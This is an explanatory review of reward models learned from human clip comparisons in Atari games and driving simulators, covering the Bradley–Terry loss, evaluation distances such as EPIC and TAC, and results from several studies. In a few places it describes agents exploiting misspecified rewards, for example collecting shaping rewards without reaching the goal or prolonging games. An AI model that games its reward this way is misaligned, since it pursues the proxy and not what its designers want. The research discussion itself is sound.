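# How well reward functions learned from human comparisons hold up in image-based games and driving simulators

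## What does it mean to learn a reward function from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated road, gets a number called a reward after each action, and gradually adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect as much reward as possible. The sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour is the return. The reward is the agent's only information about what its designers want, so somebody has to supply a function that turns behaviour into rewards. Usually a programmer writes one. The alternative is to show people pairs of short video clips of the agent, ask which clip is better, and fit a function to their answers. This fitted function, usually a neural network, is the reward model, and the agent then trains on the rewards it produces.

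*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made learning rewards from human comparisons work with modern neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), most later methods keep this framework and add ways to use fewer human labels or train the policy better.

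### Why not write the reward by hand?

Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not at all clear which function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a further problem. A reward given only for success comes too rarely for the agent to learn from, so designers add reward shaping, meaning rewards for steps towards the goal. Those steps only correlate with the goal, so an agent can learn to collect the rewards without ever reaching the goal.

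*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine published reward functions, and seven of these gave the crashing car the higher return. Eight research teams told them how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at what it did and changed the weights. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards this way and found that they overfit their rewards. The experts also tended to judge each action by itself, although the agent maximises the total reward over a whole run.

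Even when the terms of a reward function are given, their weights are hard to set. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The five who worked without extra help changed their weights 50 times on average. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in an average of 20% of runs, compared with 100% for agents trained on the reward that ships with the game. The spread around the 20% average is about what we would see if one person's reward had succeeded in every run and the other four had always failed.

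### Is comparing really easier than scoring?

A person who cannot write a formula for good driving can often still tell which of two clips shows better driving. Scoring is harder, because the scorer has to apply the same scale across hundreds of clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on robot tasks.

That was an observation from running the experiments, and direct tests are more mixed. In a machine translation study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), raters found judging pairs slightly easier than giving five-point ratings, scoring their ease at 5.69 and 4.8 out of 10. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found the reverse. Its 20 participants watched simulated robots and made about 14 good-or-bad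 ratings a minute against 8.7 comparisons, and they found comparing more demanding. But each comparison covers two clips, so they judged about 17 clips a minute when comparing, and good-or-bad is the coarsest possible scale. Comparing is probably easier than fine-grained scoring but may well be harder than good-or-bad rating, particularly when the two clips look alike, where the study found the largest difference in speed.

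Each comparison also conveys only a single bit of information, as Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. It doesn't record how much better the chosen clip was, and a person shown two bad clips can't say that both are bad.

### The training loop

In the Atari version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the loop runs as follows.

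1. The agent plays. At first its policy is random, so it plays terribly.
2. A program cuts clips of 1.7 seconds from the play and pairs them up. Three copies of the reward model predict which clip a person would choose in each of many candidate pairs, and the program keeps the pairs on which the copies disagree most. (This is a crude way of finding informative questions, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.)
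3. A person watches both clips and answers: left is better, right is better, they are equally good, or "cannot compare". An answer takes three to five seconds.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far. The model takes in the last four frames of the game as small grey images and puts out one number.
5. The agent goes on training with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using that number where the game's score would normally go. As it improves, it reaches new situations, and these supply new clips for step 2.

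The steps run at the same time, so the agent never waits for the person. This is important because an agent needs far more experience than anyone could watch. Each Atari run used 5,500 human comparisons, which took roughly five hours, and people saw less than 1% of what the agent did.

### From choices to numbers

Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards, which nobody observes, to choices, which people make. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's output when the agent observes $o_t$ and does $a_t$, and write $R_A$ for the sum of these outputs over clip A. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers A to B:

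$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

This formula is similar to the one behind Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Here, the gap between two clips' returns predicts how often people choose one over the other. If clip A has a return of 3 and clip B a return of 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen.

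The fitting procedure adjusts the reward model until such predictions match the answers as well as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the person chose A, and the reverse if they chose B. A tie sets both to one half, which moves the two returns closer together. Pairs that the person could not compare are excluded. In the example, choosing A adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing B adds 1.31, so less expected answers change the model more.

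People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is plainly better, and these mistakes can change the learned reward too much. Under the formula alone, a return gap of 10 makes the wrong answer almost impossible, so one slip adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, split evenly between the two clips, and replace $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$. The 73% in the example becomes about 71%. Predictions now stay between 5% and 95%, and the same slip adds only about 3 to the loss.

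All of this assumes that people choose between clips by adding up the reward in each one. There are other models of how people choose, and the model used affects what goal the agent learns.

### What the fitted numbers leave open

The formula depends only on the difference $R_A - R_B$. Returns of 13 and 12 give the same 73% as returns of 3 and 2, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every moment also leaves the predictions unchanged.

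Doubling every reward does change the predicted preferences. Returns of 6 and 4, for example, give a prediction of 88%, so people's answers constrain the spread of the rewards. But that spread reflects how consistently people chose, and is unrelated to points in a game or metres of road. Doubling also leaves the best policy unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the scale as arbitrary, and shift and rescale the model's outputs to an average of zero and a fixed spread before passing them to the agent. Because a learned return of 40 can't be compared with a game score of 40, studies need other measures of success.

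More data does not remove this kind of ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well. The ambiguity matters in practice only if those functions would lead an agent to behave differently.

### Online and offline training

In the online loop above, people label new clips while the agent learns, and the reward model keeps changing. In offline training, both the clips and the agent's experience come from a fixed dataset. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) took existing recordings of Atari play, collected 2,000 comparisons for each game and fitted a reward model. It then used the model to assign a reward to every moment of the recordings, and trained an agent on them without letting it play the game during training.

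Some studies mix the two by fixing the labels in advance but letting the agent gather its own experience. Christiano and colleagues tested this using only comparisons from the beginning of training. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally endlessly. Their explanation is that the agent encounters different situations as it improves, so a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the goal. A fixed set of labels may avoid this failure if its clips already show decent play. Yuan and colleagues, for example, used recordings from agents well into their training.

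### Atari games and simulated driving

Atari games are home-console games from around 1980. The agent sees the screen as pixels, the rules are simple, and the game keeps a score. Researchers can use that score as the task reward and compare the learned reward against it. They can also replace the person with a program that always chooses the clip with the higher score. These scripted labels are free, and many studies rely on them.

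Driving has no such score. Knox and colleagues list what a good drive involves: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the right balance depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road. Yuan and colleagues arrived at an eight-part task reward for the driving simulator SMARTS after many rounds of adjustment. It subtracts 40 for a collision and 0.3 for every tenth of a second. A car standing still in the wrong lane therefore loses as much in 13 or 14 seconds as it would for hitting another vehicle, and there is no agreed way to weigh delay against collisions. Comparisons between equally long clips also cannot reveal the time penalty, because it is the same for both clips.

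The two kinds of task also differ in the inputs to the reward model. An Atari reward model has to learn from raw images what matters on the screen. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues fitted only the weights on ready-made quantities such as progress along the track, which is a much smaller problem. A gap between game and driving results may therefore come from the inputs as much as from the task.

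### Four meanings of "robust"

Researchers who call a learned reward robust can mean quite different things.

- The method works in many tasks. The same recipe, with little retuning, produces good agents in Pong and in a left turn across a junction.
- The method survives bad labels. People misjudge, get tired or misunderstand the instructions, and the reward model still comes out usable. The 10% allowance is one defence. Yuan and colleagues used another: they gave paid non-experts worked examples and threw out labels from those who fell short on a set of expert answers. On the left-turn task this brought agreement with experts to 98%.
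- The reward survives a new agent. Researchers test this by relearning: they freeze the reward model and train a fresh agent on it from scratch. The fresh agent will make different mistakes and visit places that the first one never showed to anybody.
- The reward survives changed conditions, such as new scenery, traffic or vehicles. In Gran Turismo 7 the labelled clips covered 19 car models and the agent then had to drive all 552. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, Christiano and colleagues taught an agent to keep level with other cars, and changes in the background confused it. The fault could lie in the policy, the reward model or both.

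Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others. Online training can produce an excellent agent but a reward model that would mislead any other agent, because new comparisons corrected the model only in the situations the first agent encountered.

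## How do studies measure whether a learned reward is good?

Most studies train an agent on the learned reward and measure how well it performs. Others test the reward model directly or check the comparisons used to train it. The measures available depend on whether researchers have a task reward they trust, new comparisons, or people willing to watch more clips.

### Scoring the trained agent

Researchers usually fit the reward model, train a policy on its outputs and then score the policy with the task reward. They compare that score with those of two other agents. The first trains directly on the task reward, so its score is a rough upper limit. The second learns from the same number of comparisons, but a script labels them instead of people. If the second agent also scores below the first, the method is probably at fault rather than the people who made the comparisons.

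Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons, express the first of these as a ratio:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the agent trained on the learned reward}}{\text{average return of the agent trained on the task reward}}$$

Both returns are measured in task reward, so a ratio of 0.8 means the agent collected 80% of what it could have collected by training on the task reward. The ratio makes little sense when scores can be negative, as in Pong, where they range from −21 to 21.

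An agent's score is an imperfect measure of the learned reward it was trained on. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that training can fail even when the reward is correct, which leads to a low score. They also give an example in which a wrong reward leads to a top score. An agent can reach A, B or C, and people prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent still goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the worst of the three. Relearning tests catch some errors of this kind.

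The test also takes a lot of training and evaluation. Muslimani and colleagues trained five agents for every Lunar Lander reward they evaluated, and scored 125 landing attempts. The test may not be feasible with real cars, because an experimental policy would have to drive them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) describes such trials as often prohibitive.

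Driving simulators let studies measure outcomes without a reward function. The success rate is the share of runs in which the car reaches its destination without crashing or running out of time. Average speed measures efficiency. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, measures comfort, since passengers feel high jerk as lurching. Each measure alone favours some kind of bad driving. For example, a parked car has no jerk, and a car that ignores red lights may have a high average speed. Studies therefore report several measures side by side. Readers then have to decide how to weigh speed against comfort, which the learned reward was supposed to do.

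### Testing the reward model without an agent

A test that takes much less work is to set some comparisons aside before fitting, then count how often the reward model gives the higher return to the clip that people chose. This needs no task reward. Guessing scores 50%, and label noise keeps even a perfect reward function from scoring 100%. If one label in ten is wrong, it will score about 90%.

A test-set result holds only for clips like those in the test set. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that training an agent on the reward necessarily changes its behaviour. The agent looks for whatever the reward model rates highly, including behaviour the model overrates by mistake.

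Any measure that relies on recorded behaviour can fail badly, as Gleave and colleagues showed with a reward function they built for a simple maze. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, the "mirage", where it is higher than at the goal. Random play rarely reaches that spot and expert play almost never does, so the two rewards look nearly identical on recordings of either. Agents trained on the mirage reward had an average return of −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

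Where a true reward exists, researchers can also plot it against the learned one, with a dot for each stretch of behaviour. If the learned reward is good, the dots lie close to a rising line. Plots of short clips show whether the reward model assigns reward at roughly the right moments, while plots of whole games show whether small errors cancel out or build up. For example, a constant bonus at every moment would shift all the dots equally in a plot of equally long clips, so they would still lie close to a line. Over whole games, the same bonus adds more to long games than to short ones, and an agent could learn to prolong the game.

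Gleave and colleagues summarized plots of this kind as a single distance, based on the correlation between the two sets of returns, and found it unreliable. In a toy task with random starting positions, the distance between two rewards with the same best policy was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, when it should have been zero.

### Distances between reward functions

A direct measure of how far a learned reward is from the true one would be convenient because it would involve no agent, but it can't be a simple subtraction, since two reward functions can contain very different numbers and still lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and so does potential shaping. Potential shaping gives every situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as closeness to the goal, then adds reward when the potential increases and subtracts it when the potential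 decreases. Formally, a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent can't gain reward by going back and forth, and its best policy stays the same.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to ignore both kinds of difference. It first replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$, for doing $a$ in $s$ and arriving in $s'$, with

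$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over randomly drawn situations $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$. The first two terms inside the brackets cancel whatever potential $s'$ and $s$ have contributed, and the third removes any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of recorded moves. Correlation is unaffected by scale. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

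In the maze, a reward model fitted to scripted comparisons had an EPIC distance of about 0.07 from the true reward on random play. Agents trained on it had an average return of −5.6, nearly as good as agents trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them did about as badly as those trained on the mirage reward. The mirage reward's distance was only 0.02 on random play, but 0.40 when the recordings mixed random and expert play. EPIC is therefore informative if the recordings are varied enough.

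Later distances address other weaknesses of EPIC:

- EPIC pairs situations at random, so it asks the reward model about impossible moves. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a household robot teleporting across a room. The model has never seen anything similar, and its output could be anything. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw moves that could more or less happen.
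- STARC distances, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, come with a proof about regret, the return an agent loses by pursuing the wrong reward. A small distance limits the worst-case regret, and a large one guarantees that the worst case is bad. Values near 0 mean that two rewards rank policies in nearly the same order, and values near 1 that they rank them in nearly the opposite order, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).
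- Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, found that EPIC and DARD go wrong when the data cover few of the conceivable moves. This is common. On a grid of 100 squares there are at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and end, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their own distance, which they tested on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge among other tasks, is meant for such data.

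Skalse and colleagues say that STARC distances require little computation. Nyanhongo and colleagues disagree, at least for large environments, because the distances depend on estimates of long-run returns that can take about as much computation as training a policy.

This dispute hardly matters for driving. All of these distances compare two reward functions, so to grade a learned reward we need another one that we already trust. A game's score can serve as that reference, but a hand-written driving reward usually can't. For example, the SMARTS reward penalizes a short standstill about as much as a collision, so if we measured distance from it, a learned reward would get a worse grade for treating collisions as more serious.

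Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to evaluate a learned reward when the true reward is unknown. One is to fit a stand-in for the true reward to a very large set of human data, and measure the learned reward's distance from it. The other is to compare learned rewards with each other, and trust a reward more when several different methods produce it. The second seems weak when the methods all used the same labels, because they could all have learned the same mistake.

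### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure that replaces the true reward with a person's rankings. A person compares pairs of behaviours. A program calculates the return of each behaviour under the reward function in question, which may be learned or hand-written, and sorts the pairs into four groups:

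- $P$ pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way
- $Q$ pairs that they rank in opposite ways
- $X_0$ pairs that only the reward function ties
- $Y_0$ pairs that only the person ties

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is then Kendall's tau-b, a measure of agreement between rankings that dates from 1945:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

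Suppose a person ranks 10 pairs, with no ties. The reward function agrees on 7, disagrees on 2 and ties 1. TAC is then $5/\sqrt{10 \times 9}$, or about 0.53, on a scale from −1 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement).

If there are no ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus one, so 90% accuracy corresponds to a TAC of 0.8. TAC therefore shares the main weakness of held-out accuracy, which is that it covers only the behaviours somebody ranked. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing behaviours that differ clearly, for instance by taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small test world, scores from 12 well-chosen behaviours correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

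Rescaling a reward function also leaves its TAC score unchanged, and so does potential shaping, as long as both behaviours in a pair start from the same situation or the same mix of situations. Clips cut from different points in a game generally don't meet this condition, so two reward functions with the same best policy could get different TAC scores on such clips.

TAC is also limited because it counts every pair equally. In the same paper's driving example, a reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 and so ranks above the parked car, whereas most people would prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so TAC is 0.67, which looks respectable even though the one disagreement is about whether a 10% risk of crashing is acceptable.

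### Does TAC help people choose rewards?

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose the better reward function from each of several pairs, for an agent that looks for food and water on a four-by-four grid. They also saw 12 behaviours that a domain expert had ranked by preference. With only the reward functions and this ranking, they picked the function that trains the better agent 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also saw each function's TAC, they were right 93% of the time and rated their workload at 2.0 instead of 3.2 on a seven-point scale.

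However, the expert's ranking came from a program that ordered the behaviours by how long the agent went without hunger. The researchers used the same measure to decide which reward was better, so the TAC scores already contained information about the right answer. The study shows that practitioners can use such information far better as a number than as a set of clips, but it does not show how well TAC works when a person's ranking is inconsistent or incomplete.

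The comparisons in the 2026 Lunar Lander study came from a person, one of its authors, who judged 148 pairs of clips. The 11 participants saw 15 of these pairs. Each time they changed the reward weights, they all saw the new returns for both clips in each pair, and six also saw the TAC. Agents trained on these six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the other five. Those five could have worked out the TAC by counting pairs, so the benefit presumably came from having one number to improve.

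With so few people, some of the difference may be luck. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, and the p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.08. Muslimani and colleagues then turned TAC into Soft-TAC, a loss function for fitting reward models, and tried it in Gran Turismo 7.

### When the task reward grades human labels

Using the task's own measure as the expert made the 2025 study easier to run. A similar shortcut, scoring the agent on the task reward, is common in studies with human labels, where it causes a more serious problem. If people want something other than what the task reward measures, an agent that learns their preferences perfectly still gets a low score. Scripted labels don't have this problem because they come from the same function that grades the agent, so comparing human with scripted labels this way is partly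 circular.

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports the most careful comparison of this kind, on a simulated two-legged walker. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and received the last of its 1,000 labels after 190,000 steps. The table shows the average normalised returns before and after that point.

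| Task | Human labels, before | Scripted labels, before | Human labels, after | Scripted labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people gave worse guidance once the clips came close to the target behaviour and were hard to tell apart. That is plausible, but the numbers don't show whether people gave bad guidance or wanted something other than what the task reward measures. In their example, the "walk" that the agent learned from people was a run, with both feet off the ground. Agents trained for walking with human labels still got 80% of the benchmark score on the task reward, so that score doesn't measure walking as most people understand it.

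The user study by Kharyal and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. Its eight participants often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same task return. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people care about things the task reward leaves out, but the participants could also have been rating inconsistently.

Agreement between labellers helps to explain why labels contradict the task reward. If 50 people independently contradict it, careless mistakes are an unlikely explanation. If they split evenly, the pair may be hard to judge, or tastes may differ. Agreement with experts, such as the 98% in the left-turn task, helps to check whether non-experts understood the instructions, but this check assumes that the experts' standard is right. High agreement does not guarantee a better agent either. Metcalf and colleagues found that training only on pairs with high agreement made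 no meaningful difference. The most direct test is to have people compare the finished agents, ideally people who did not label the training clips.

### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Ordinary scripted labels are also unrealistic in that they are never wrong. B-Pref therefore contains simulated teachers with built-in errors. All of them start from the task reward, and each departs from it in one way:

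- The random teacher chooses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it often picks the worse clip when the returns are close.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is. This is twice the error rate that Christiano and colleagues allowed for.
- The skipping teacher gives no answer if both clips have low returns.
- The tying teacher calls two clips equal if their returns are close.
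- The short-sighted teacher gives each moment 10% less weight than the next one. A moment ten steps before the end of a clip counts for about a third as much as the last.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms with these teachers on four simulated robot tasks. Both did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, but often did badly with the random and mistaken ones. With a four-legged robot, the skipping and tying teachers worked better than the perfect one, likely because the perfect teacher always picks one clip over the other, even when the difference is trivial.

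These simulated teachers are harder to learn from than a perfect one, but they still differ greatly from people. Their errors are independent, whereas many people may share the same misunderstanding, such as accepting a run as a walk. B-Pref also leaves out learning from images and tasks with rare rewards, and many Atari games involve both.

### How often do studies test with people?

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 studies of learning from comparisons published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half had tested their algorithm with people other than the authors. Of those that had, 41% included non-experts, or at most nine studies. None gave enough information about who the participants were. Authors know what the agent is supposed to do and how the reward model will use their answers, so their labels are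 probably cleaner than other people's.

Muslimani and Taylor then tested their own method with 16 people on two simple tasks that involve swinging up a pole. On one, the method worked about as well with human labels as with scripted ones. But to save the participants' time, they chose tasks that an agent can learn from 40 or 48 comparisons. In the walker study, the gap between human and scripted labels appeared only after 1,000 comparisons, so a test this short could easily miss such a gap.

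## How well do learned rewards work in Atari games?

On some Atari games, agents trained on learned rewards play about as well as agents trained on the game's own score, but on others they make very little progress. Changing the learning algorithm or adding a few recordings of a person playing can also completely change the result on a single game. Two studies from 2017 and 2018 provide most of the game-by-game evidence, and newer work adds human labels on a few games.

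### Seven games with the same settings

The experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* covered seven Atari games, with paid contractors making 5,500 comparisons for each. The contractors first played each game for five minutes, because short clips often don't show clearly what a game is about. Then they picked the clip in which better things happened, ignoring how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached.

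Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score so that the reward model couldn't read it. They also hid from the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended, since an agent can learn a good deal about what to avoid from that information alone. Training an agent took about a day and $25 of computing. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36.

The table shows how agents trained on scripted labels did against agents trained on the score itself.

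| Game | What the instructions asked for | Scripted labels against the game's score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | Shoot enemy ships, don't get shot | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
| Pong | Get the ball past the opponent | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | Shoot fish and submarines, pick up divers, don't run out of air | Close in the end, but slower |
| Q*bert | Change the colour of blocks, don't fall off or hit enemies | Close in the end, but slower |
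| Space Invaders | Shoot enemy ships, don't get shot | Never equal, but often past the first level |
| Breakout | Break blocks with the ball, don't drop it | Never equal: about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Pass other cars, don't let them pass | Agents had difficulty learning from either |

On most games, agents trained with human labels did as well as agents trained with the same number of scripted labels, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained with 40% fewer scripted labels (around 3,300 instead of 5,500). Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons: people made mistakes, different contractors judged by different standards, and contractors worked at an uneven pace, so many labels came from the same narrow stretch of training. But they trained only one agent per game with human labels and averaged three for every other condition, so a small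 gap on any one game could be luck.

Q*bert was one of two exceptions. In this game, a character hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colour, and the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues think this may be because short clips of Q*bert are confusing to judge.

In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels outperformed the one trained on the game's score. An agent that starts by acting at random rarely passes another car, so it has few successful passes to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, so their labels worked as reward shaping.

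OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes videos with a bar showing the approval the reward model predicts at each moment. The bar suggests that agents learned to value oxygen in Seaquest, anticipate points in Breakout and Pong, and recover from crashes in Enduro. These are selected examples, but they are encouraging because nobody had programmed the reward model to recognize oxygen or a crash.

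### Teaching a goal that the game doesn't score

These tests all measure whether comparisons can replace an existing score. The method is more useful if it can teach behavior the game doesn't score, such as keeping level with other cars in Enduro. For that agent, passing and being passed counted as equally bad, and driving on an empty road was acceptable.

After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, the agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode. Training on the ordinary game used more than four times as many comparisons. However, the researchers made these comparisons themselves and knew exactly which behaviour they wanted. They also had no score to check the agent against, so the evidence is a description and a video.

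Another experiment helps separate the effect of using comparisons from the other difficulties. Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models directly on the total reward of each clip, a number that no human labeller could supply. The two kinds of training data gave very different results on individual games, but neither was better overall. This is a little surprising, because a comparison contains much less information than a total. Part of the explanation is that the researchers had limited every game reward to between −1 and 1, so the totals also contained little information about the size of each reward.

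### Where agents needed demonstrations

People can compare only what the agent does, so if it never leaves the first room, their comparisons can't teach the reward model what is good about the second. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to solve this by adding demonstrations, which are recordings of a person playing. They kept six of the seven games, dropping Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores any points.

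Training ran as follows.

1. The agent learned to imitate a professional game tester, from three to nine recorded episodes per game.
2. It played on its own, and a person or a script compared 500 pairs of clips from this play. The program fitted a first reward model to these answers.
3. The agent trained on the learned reward for 50 million steps, while 6,300 more comparisons came in at a falling rate. Throughout, an extra term in the training objective pulled it towards the tester's choices.

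This makes 6,800 labels, or about nine hours of work at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. They also tried 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. Most of the experiments used scripted labels.

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress. In Hero they made some, but additional labels didn't help. In Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and the smallest number of labels outscored agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement.

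In every game except Private Eye, agents trained on both labels and demonstrations did better than agents that only imitated the tester. In Private Eye, adding labels seriously hurt performance unless Ibarz and colleagues also generated comparisons from the demonstrations. They paired each clip of the agent's early play with a random clip of the tester's play and marked the tester's clip as better. This gave 1,000 extra comparisons without any human work and raised scores in all three exploration games.

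Demonstrations can also lower an agent's score. In Enduro, the tester averaged 641 points, and agents trained without demonstrations reached about 1,600. Agents trained with demonstrations and the automatic comparisons reached only about 1,200, probably because the training kept pulling them towards the tester's weaker play. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed that pull, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Breakout, the best strategy is to tunnel through the wall of blocks and let the ball bounce around behind it. The tester never did this, so automatic comparisons that favoured the tester's play lowered the agents' scores.

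Agents trained with demonstrations were also sensitive to small visual differences. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally blacked out the score in a slightly different place in the recorded demonstrations than on the agent's screen. In the games that depended most on demonstrations, this reduced the agents' scores to zero. Adding noise to the images during training, a possible way to make the agents less sensitive to such differences, made them play significantly worse.

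### Human labels against scripted labels, again

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison between human and scripted labels, this time with demonstrations. Their contractors had no experience of reinforcement learning and, as in 2017, were told to judge only what the clips showed. Human labels beat scripted ones only in Beamrider. They gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and similar results in the other five games.

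This list differs from the 2017 one. Q*bert, the only game on which human labels failed outright in 2017, was among the games where human and scripted labels did about equally well. Pong, which had caused no special trouble in 2017, was among the worst. A failure of human labels on a game in one study may therefore not recur in the next.

Mistakes by the labellers account for only some of the gap. The contractors' answers contradicted the game's score 5% to 10% of the time. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to scripted labels at rates in this range, the errors had little effect in most games but greatly lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors seem to have taught a somewhat different goal, because they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

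Luck may have contributed in Breakout, since scores depended heavily on whether an agent happened to discover tunnelling, and there was again only one run with human labels. Luck is a less convincing explanation in Pong, where agents solved the game with very few scripted labels in every set-up but still improved a lot when the number of human labels doubled.

### How much depends on the learning algorithm?

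The two studies also trained their agents with different algorithms. Christiano and colleagues used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. Ibarz and colleagues used a version of DQN (deep Q-network), which learns to predict how much reward will follow each action and then mostly takes the action with the highest prediction. DQN also stores past experience and learns from it many times, and the program recalculates the rewards with the current reward model each time so that they aren't outdated.

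Ibarz and colleagues published approximate scores for both algorithms on the six games shared by the studies. All the agents learned from scripted labels, without demonstrations.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
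| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
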